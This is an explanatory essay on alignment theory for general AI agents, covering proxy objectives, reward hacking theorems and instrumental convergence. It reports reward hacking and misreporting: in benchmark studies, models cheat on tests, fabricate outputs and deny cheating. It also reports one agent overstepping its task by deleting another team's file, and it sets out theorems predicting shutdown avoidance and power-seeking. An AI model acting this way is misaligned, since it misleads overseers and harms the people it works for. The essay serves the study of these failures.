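# Why general, goal-pursuing AI agents would need strict limits on their objectives, actions or knowledge to stay aligned

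## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its theory concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. An agent is very general if it performs well across most kinds of task, including ones nobody built it for. According to a long-standing claim in alignment theory, a very general agent will not stay aligned unless its developers tightly limit what it pursues, what it can do or what it knows. The claim leaves open the possibility that a research breakthrough could make these limits unnecessary.

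"Aligned" is the most demanding word in the claim. An aligned system reliably does what its principals (the people or bodies it acts for) intend, including in new situations. A system that passes every test but goes wrong in the first unfamiliar case was never aligned in this sense. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, adds that good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because a system can act as if it cared about people's wishes without doing so. By "care" he means that people have enough reason to trust the system with their lives, not that it feels emotion. He also points out that whether a system is aligned depends on whose wishes count. An assistant may be loyal to its user, put the public first, or, as a usual compromise, obey the user except where that would harm others or break the law.

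The claim applies most strongly to agents with open-ended goals, which have no natural stopping point and no fixed list of permitted means. An example is "Make this company as profitable as possible." "Win this game" is not open-ended, because the game ends and its rules list the legal moves.

### How general, and how agentic?

Both properties come in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and derived four dimensions from them, each graded from 0 to 5.

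Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At grade 0 the system does only what its principal dictates, and at grade 5 it does everything without oversight. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change the surroundings, and its grade depends on both where the system operates and what it can do there. A weak system in the physical world gets the same grade as a moderately powerful one that can affect the world only through people. Goal complexity is lowest when the system pursues one goal directly, higher when it must break goals into many competing subgoals, and highest when it generates its own goals. Generality ranges from playing a single game to doing every kind of human cognitive work.

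Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a part of agency, whereas the claim keeps the two apart. The simplest translation is to read their first three dimensions as agency and the fourth as generality. They graded four systems:

| | AlphaGo (plays Go) | ChatGPT-3.5 (answers questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo (self-driving car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
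| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A chess engine would almost certainly get the same grades as AlphaGo, since the reasons for those grades aren't specific to Go. It picks its moves unaided, pursues one goal over many steps, affects only the board and can only play chess. It is as autonomous as the tool-using language model, yet people don't worry about chess engines, so autonomy alone can't be what makes an agent worrying. The question-answering model is far more general, but it affects the world only through the person who reads its answer.

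Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra is a more current example. According to OpenAI's launch page, it fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, builds websites, and installs and tests software on its own. It scores 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its goal complexity is at least 4, and its generality is plausibly between 3 and 4. Its autonomy is probably still 3, the grade for systems that do most things alone but need a person for critical decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

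A single grade for generality hides how unevenly a model can perform across tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", expert at many hard tasks but unable to do others that most people find simple. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own research work, where agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of another type.

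Still, agents are clearly doing more work on their own. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026 without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. Staff may also have got better at choosing which tasks to hand over. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) gives model-based estimates that about a quarter of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours.

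None of the four dimensions measures open-endedness, and goal complexity is not a substitute for it. A self-driving car is rated 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but its task ends when it reaches the destination. A much simpler goal, such as "make as many paperclips as possible", can have no end point.

### Where an agent's goals come from

An objective is whatever a system is trained or told to achieve. In reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, it has a mathematical form. At each step *t* the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward *r*. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps situations to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

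$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here *T* is the last step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Optimisation is the search for that maximum. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, which captures everything the designers want. For an agent that runs errands on the internet, somebody has to decide how to score its work.

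A language model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In Aguirre's outline of the training, an algorithm checks how a score changes as the weights change, moves them in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. At first the score measures how well the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning follows, in which people or other AI systems rate the network's outputs and the ratings serve as reward. At this stage the network is the policy, the text so far is the situation, and the next fragment is the action.

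That yields a chat model. To turn it into an agent, developers add tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and scaffolding, which is software that passes the network's output to the tools and returns the results to the network, repeating this until the task is finished. They usually also train the model further to use the tools well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts chat exchanges, which are often short and self-contained, with agents, which can work for minutes or hours. But the network underneath may be the same, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat their profiles as dynamic and want people to reassess a system when its tools or setting change.

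A Go program has the same goal during play as it had in training. Developers train a language-model agent on rewards for something broader, roughly being helpful, and the user later gives it a goal in an instruction. Aguirre thinks a system can also form goals that relate only very indirectly to its training. So "objective" can refer to the reward or to the instruction. Nobody writes down the goal that the finished system actually pursues, and it may not match either of them.

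### The "pick two" conjecture

The claim is one case of the "pick two" conjecture, which holds that an AI system can fully have any two of generality, agency and alignment only by compromising on the third. A question-answering model stays general and aligned by giving up agency, since it only answers questions and leaves any action to people. A self-driving car has agency and stays aligned by giving up generality. Because it only drives, its designers can write explicit safety rules for most situations it will meet. The claim covers the remaining case, in which a fully general and fully agentic system has to give up alignment unless it is limited in some other way.

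This claim is a conjecture. Nobody has defined the three properties precisely enough to prove a trade-off between them, and the support for it comes partly from a pattern among existing systems. That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aguirre, writing in March 2025, attributed the passivity of chat models largely to incompetence, and these were the models that seemed to show that general systems stay safe by not acting. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a twenty-step task only about half the time. If a system lacks agency because it would do the task badly, its good behaviour is weak evidence that alignment required the lack of agency. Developers have since given such models tools and hours of working time, and whether these agents remain aligned as their grades rise is a better test than the earlier pattern. The rest of the case for the conjecture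 depends on arguments about why generality and agency make objectives hard to state and behaviour hard to check.

Aguirre's own warning also uses three terms, but with intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) in place of alignment. He draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as overlapping circles and marks the region where all three meet as the zone of transformative power and risk. At the time, he wrote, only humans occupied it. Including intelligence fills a gap in "pick two", which does not account for how capable a system is. A general agent can be badly misaligned but do little harm if it is incompetent. Several of the dangers Aguirre lists, including war and the concentration of power, would in his view remain even if alignment succeeded. That is partly why he wants governments to block the full combination and developers to build controllable tools instead. His diagram is also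 a conjecture about where danger lies, and it does not prove that systems combining all three properties are uncontrollable.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who write about governance, take a position close to the claim, though they make no such sweeping prediction. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. Read literally, their position is stricter than the claim because it requires both the limits and the alignment.

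### Three ways to limit an agent that paints cars

To illustrate what the limits would involve, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines a very capable agent with a harmless order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is getting it to do only that. It might paint everything in the world pink, to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint and pink lighting because white paint is cheaper. It might build self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the job is done, or fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. It also must not run over people standing between it and a car, or choose a poisonous paint to save money.

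A constraint on objectives changes what the agent pursues, how hard it pursues it or how far ahead it looks. Yudkowsky discusses an agent that prefers plans with few side effects, so that it paints the cars and leaves the rest of the world much as it was. But he warns that the agent might keep its measured impact low by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the paint. He therefore also wants the agent to optimise mildly, which means that it stops once it has painted the cars and kept the side effects reasonably small, rather than searching for ways to do better on either. In the formula above, these constraints change the reward, lower γ or stop the search before it reaches the maximum.

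A constraint on actions limits what the agent is able or permitted to do without changing its goal. The painting agent might have a budget, a list of approved suppliers and no access to a laboratory. Yudkowsky would have it ask the user before it develops any new technology or takes any new resources. He also wants an abort button that stops both the agent and any painting machines it has already released.

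A constraint on knowledge restricts what the agent learns or can represent. The painting agent could know all about paint, cars and roads but have only the crudest model of human minds, which would leave it poorly equipped to talk owners out of their objections or deceive its supervisors. Yudkowsky's short 2015 entry *Epistemic exclusion* defines the general idea as an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a deliberately restricted way. This is difficult because facts about one part of the world are often evidence about another. Yudkowsky asks how one would build a system that predicts everything in the world superbly except the contents of your basement, and suspects that it would construct something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. The painting agent has this problem too, because to predict where the cars will be on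 Monday morning it has to predict what their drivers will do. Yudkowsky allows that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in comments on Yudkowsky's list of problems that an agent could learn most of these limits, so researchers would not have to design them one by one. In his approach, the agent treats the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid such effects without a separate definition of impact. The agent would still have limits, but it would learn them from human judgement during training. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how far to rely on learning, but Christiano said he might later endorse something like Yudkowsky's approach for any parts of the learning problem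 that turned out to be especially hard and important.

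## Why is it so hard to state a general agent's objective?

The instruction "Paint all the cars pink" leaves out nearly everything the user cares about, such as not hurting pedestrians or using poisonous paint, and nobody could write an instruction that covers everything. So developers usually give an agent a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, a shop that wants happy customers might use their ratings. The proxy can closely match the real aim when the developers choose it, but stop matching it once a capable agent works to raise the proxy.

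### How a good proxy goes bad

Suppose a principal values two things, in amounts *a* and *b*, that draw on the same budget of 100 units. Each has diminishing returns:

$$V=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b},\qquad a+b=100$$

The agent's proxy counts only *a*. The agent starts at *a* = 10 and keeps moving units from *b* to *a*.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
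| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first forty units, because *a* is scarce and each extra unit of it is worth more than the unit of *b* it replaces. After the even split, every further unit does net harm, even though the proxy keeps rising. By *a* = 90 the whole gain is gone, and the last ten units lose more than the first forty gained.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In the example, an agent too weak to get past *a* = 40 would look aligned, because its testers would see the proxy and the true value rise together. A stronger agent with the same proxy would do damage. Success with one agent is therefore poor evidence that the same objective will suit a more capable one.

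Adding *b* to the proxy easily fixes the problem here. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when people value too many things to list. In the paper's model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a resource constraint forces trade-offs. The robot increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows, and the human never revises the proxy.

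Their main theorem needs two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns and rising costs. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall very low. Under these conditions, whichever attributes the proxy includes, the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level if the missing attribute can fall far enough. In the square-root example, the principal always keeps a value of 10 because the missing attribute, *b*, can't go below zero. If *b* were something like public health, which can get much worse, the principal would have no such guarantee.

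Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, users and owners together eventually become worse off than at the start.

The proof is solid, but the model is very simple. A real company would probably notice the damage and change the metric, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the objective can avoid the loss if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. NeurIPS's 2020 review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* welcomed the formal treatment but noted a concern about how far it applied to real systems of the time. The theorem is best read as describing what happens when a strong optimiser pursues a fixed, incomplete objective without interruption.

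### When is a proxy impossible to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, took up a stricter question. They asked whether improving a policy's proxy score could ever make it worse by the true reward. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected total true reward and *J*₂ its expected total proxy reward. The pair of rewards is "hackable" if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

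$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the one room it leaves out is worth no more than either room it counts.

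That safety depends on the robot having to either clean a room or leave it. If it can also act at random, it could toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, which gives an expected proxy score and an expected true value of 0.5 each. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy is now hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

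Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If we picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction, a policy's score is how far it lies in that direction. If the policies fill even a small region, two different directions always rank some pair of points in opposite orders. So a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives them all the same score and is therefore useless.

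A useful, unhackable proxy is easier to find when the list of policies is finite. One can turn the reward direction just until two policies tie, before any pair swaps places. The original theorem said that such a proxy exists for nearly any finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line, because if they did, every policy would tie at the same moment.

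These results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current step. The definition of an unhackable reward is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Many agents will never game a hackable proxy. The theorem rules out a guarantee that they won't, but it doesn't predict how often they will.

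### What generality adds

Neither theorem applies only to general agents. A narrow robot that acts at random can also have a hackable reward. But narrowness has a practical advantage for designers, because they can go through the possibilities. The cleaning robot that doesn't randomise has eight policies, which a person could check in a few minutes.

A general agent faces situations that its designers never considered. It also has more ways to reach a goal in each situation. For example, an agent that can write programs and send messages has options that a cleaning robot lacks. Every extra option has side effects, most of which nobody thought to mention in the objective because no earlier system could cause them.

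*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

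Marklund and colleagues try to put a number on "too many". They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and ask how much information about people's preferences a safe one must contain. In simplified form, their answer is

$$\text{bits needed}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\times D$$

Here *D* grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and *p* is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Because *p* is usually tiny, the designer must in effect supply a long list of safe outcomes in case the first ones can't be achieved. For a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

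This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only a little, by grouping outcomes with the same value into clusters and treating the clusters as independent. Human preferences are far more regular than this. For example, someone who objects to poisonous paint will also object to poisonous glue.

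People already cope with incomplete instructions from one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to an employment contract, since neither can cover every situation. Contracts work anyway because outside structures, such as law and social norms, fill the gaps. The paper calls for AI systems that can use those structures to interpret their objectives, as human employees do with their contracts. The main objection to all of this theory centres on whether language models can already do this.

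### Right objective, wrong goal

An agent can go wrong because its designers made a mistake in the objective, but it can also go wrong when they made none. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an early example of each kind of failure. In a toy world from 2017, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants. This objective was wrong because it counted only the dry plants the agent could see, so the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

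In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The objective was fine, but getting keys led to opening chests, so an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would also have done well in training. When the researchers moved the agent to a world with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. A better reward function for the same training levels might not have helped. The agent needed levels where pursuing keys and pursuing chests led to different behaviour.

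The two failures often occur together in language models. A finished model receives no reward for its score when an outside evaluator tests it. If it cheats anyway, a likely explanation is that a faulty reward reinforced cheating during training, and the model continues to cheat on tests that resemble training.

Good behaviour can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) recreated toy worlds like the tomato one in text, with one reward that the model could see and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. In several worlds, leading models scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden one, without any training on the tasks. In a world about interruption, some scored well on the hidden reward only because they had misunderstood how the world worked.

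### How often do current models game their objectives?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying a stated objective in a way that its author didn't want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives early figures for modern agents. METR tested OpenAI's model o3 on software and AI research tasks and found gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its broader set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because there the model could read the whole scoring program. In one case, METR asked for a fast piece of code, and o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already worked out, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing.

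Coding tasks are easy to cheat on because a program marks them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) therefore built eight settings, most of them unrelated to coding. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a batch of small jobs, but the file for one job was empty and the marking script checked only the format of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script and then made up a summary of the missing article.

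They also tested four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier rate. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others, which is consistent with much of this training using coding and mathematics problems. *SpecBench* (2026), another benchmark, cites work by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming from 0.6% to 13.9%. These increases are roughly what one would expect from Goodhart's law. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

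By mid-2026, some rates of reward hacking had become very high. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

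The trend then reversed, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts a task as violated if the model gamed it in any attempt. In one comparison of 104 tasks, OpenAI's rate rose from 1.92% with GPT-5.1 to 68.27% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaming fell with the next releases, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with the largest drops on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, though Fable 5.1 gamed slightly more than Fable 5 on a different benchmark. Part of the earlier rise may reflect opportunity, because the test set-ups differed in whether models could reach the internet or a project's past versions, where answers may be available.

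In the newest comparison, the security firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. One agent, assigned to free space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

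So gaming doesn't consistently rise with capability. Rogero found that earlier studies also disagreed, as some reported more gaming from stronger models while *SpecBench* reported less. Developers' training choices seem to matter a great deal. It is less clear how far the low rates carry over to real work. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lists the model's awareness of being tested as one limitation. METR had warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully, because penalising the cheating that a monitor catches also rewards the cheating it misses.

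### Do models that understand people need an exact objective?

In most of the theory above, an agent takes its objective literally. Thorstad argues that this picture is out of date. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

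Thorstad tests a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused, and explained that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and reduce suffering. He similarly argues, about the keys and chests, that a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is unlikely to confuse the two. He accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralisation will occur, but denies that anyone has shown them on a scale that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

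This objection seriously weakens the information argument of Marklund and colleagues. If a model can infer from a short order that pedestrians matter, the designer doesn't need to spell out millions of safe outcomes, because training on human writing has already supplied much of what the order leaves out.

The reply is that a model can understand what a user intends without being motivated to do it. METR showed o3 its own plan for the fast-code task and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR then tried different instructions on another task, with 20 runs each. In the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended, 80% when it asked the model not to cheat, and 70% when it wrote "Please do not reward hack." With so few runs, these differences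 mean little, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem.

In a small replication that BlueDot published, clearer instructions had no effect on o3, which still cheated in all ten runs. Adding a line that threatened disqualification for cheating cut this to three. If o3 had misunderstood the task, the clarification would probably have helped and the threat would probably have done little.

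These results weaken Thorstad's test, since GPT-4o only described what it would do, but they don't refute his broader claim. On some tasks o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted, so misunderstanding probably explains part of the gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had more success reducing gaming with instructions. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gamed little to begin with, and almost eliminated it in a setting about logging sales. But unlike a typical user, they knew which exploit to forbid.

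Evidence for the more alarming forms of gaming is also limited, as Thorstad would expect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined an experiment in which models learned simple gaming and then sometimes tampered with their own reward. They did so in under 1% of new cases, after artificial training, though further training did not remove the behaviour. Based on this and one other study, the review rated the evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible". The 2026 tests supply far more results than the review considered, but they mostly show cheating on tasks, which is very different from seizing power.

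Gemini 3.8 Flash could presumably explain why an agent shouldn't delete another team's file, so the gap between 62.8% and 0.8% in Gray Swan's figures is unlikely to come mainly from a difference in understanding. That supports the distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. The figures also suggest that training can bring the two much closer together, which is more encouraging than the theorems alone.

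An agent that understands what people mean is easier to instruct, because a user can leave most things unsaid and often still get sensible behaviour. But to train a model to act on what it understands, developers have to reward something, and they can't directly measure whether it did what the user meant. They use a judge's opinion or an automatic check, and both are proxies. METR expects models to learn to convince the judge that a response is good instead of doing what the user intended.

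## Why would agents with different goals resist shutdown and gather resources?

Developers can only reward proxies for what they want, so they can't be sure which goal an agent will end up with. They may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. An agent can't calculate digits of pi, run a company or cure a disease while switched off, so any of these goals gives it a reason to stay on. Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share a few instrumental ones.

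The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with different goals would resist shutdown and gather resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, summarises their arguments. An intelligent agent would want to survive, gain resources, improve itself and keep its present goals, since an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If he is right, greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an agent care about people, and the agent would still have reasons to stop them from switching it off and to take resources they were using.

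These reasons are much stronger for open-ended goals. An agent that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more computers and more time. By contrast, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, but only until it delivers the milk. A bounded goal therefore weakens the case for gathering resources more than the case for resisting shutdown mid-task.

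Most of the research concerns shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives two reasons for this focus. An agent that can't act has no power, so nearly any power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown. And if an agent doesn't resist shutdown, the damage it can do is probably limited, because people will turn it off as soon as they notice a problem, provided they notice in time.

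### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the thesis mathematically. In a small example of the argument, an agent can either shut down or walk into a hallway that leads to rooms A, B and C. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. The agent cares about its average reward over an endless run, so only the final state matters.

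Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal, and we draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so there is a one in four chance that shutdown is the best choice and a three in four chance that the hallway is.

The argument doesn't need random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest number falls on shutdown in six of these and on a room in the other 18, so the hallway is the better choice three times as often. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the final states available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action, which keeps more options open, is the better choice in at least as many rearrangements as the second. This is what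 "most reward functions" means in their results.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a state *s*, averaged over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s* under reward function *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total to the scale of a single reward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Entering the hallway is therefore usually optimal, and it also counts as power-seeking.

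An action can lead to more power without being optimal for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts. If we also draw a reward for the hallway, the hallway and shutdown are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent shuts down half the time.

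The agent in the example also avoids room A three times in four, so that frequency alone doesn't make shutdown special. Shutdown differs because it prevents the agent from reaching any other state, whereas in most real environments an agent can leave a room after entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that dies immediately can reach only one end state, but one that survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

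### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

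Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. Their result depends on whether the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its reward function, isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

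This connects power-seeking to generality, because people want to be able to give a general agent many different tasks. Capability matters too. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better can learn to reach many outcomes, most of which require leaving the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will then produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so this doesn't tell us how the agents they build will behave.

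Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They assume that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, as the key-collecting agent did when it learned to value keys over chests. Training does not limit the rewards this goal assigns to states the agent never visited. They then consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives it access to *n* states that it can revisit repeatedly.

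Suppose the learned goal favours shutdown. Then shutdown must have a higher reward than any of those *n* states. Swap its reward with that of one of them, and the resulting goal fits the training data equally well. But the agent now prefers to carry on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly. There are *n* such swaps, so every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't. If all the goals that fit training are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

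$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine such states, that is 90%. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is far-sighted, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), researchers have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal policies, for learned goals under assumptions like these, and for agents in small grid worlds, but nobody yet knows whether leading models internally represent shutdown as something to avoid. Turner has warned against applying his theorems directly to trained systems, because reward shapes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become what the network tries to maximise.

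### Would agents pursue power just because it is useful?

A billion dollars might help Gallow with his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. Similarly, Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that power would help with many goals is therefore not enough to show that agents will pursue it. It is even harder to show that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs this claim.

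Some people reply that acquiring power would have few downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That is awkward for anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, which is a reason to be cautious about such assumptions.

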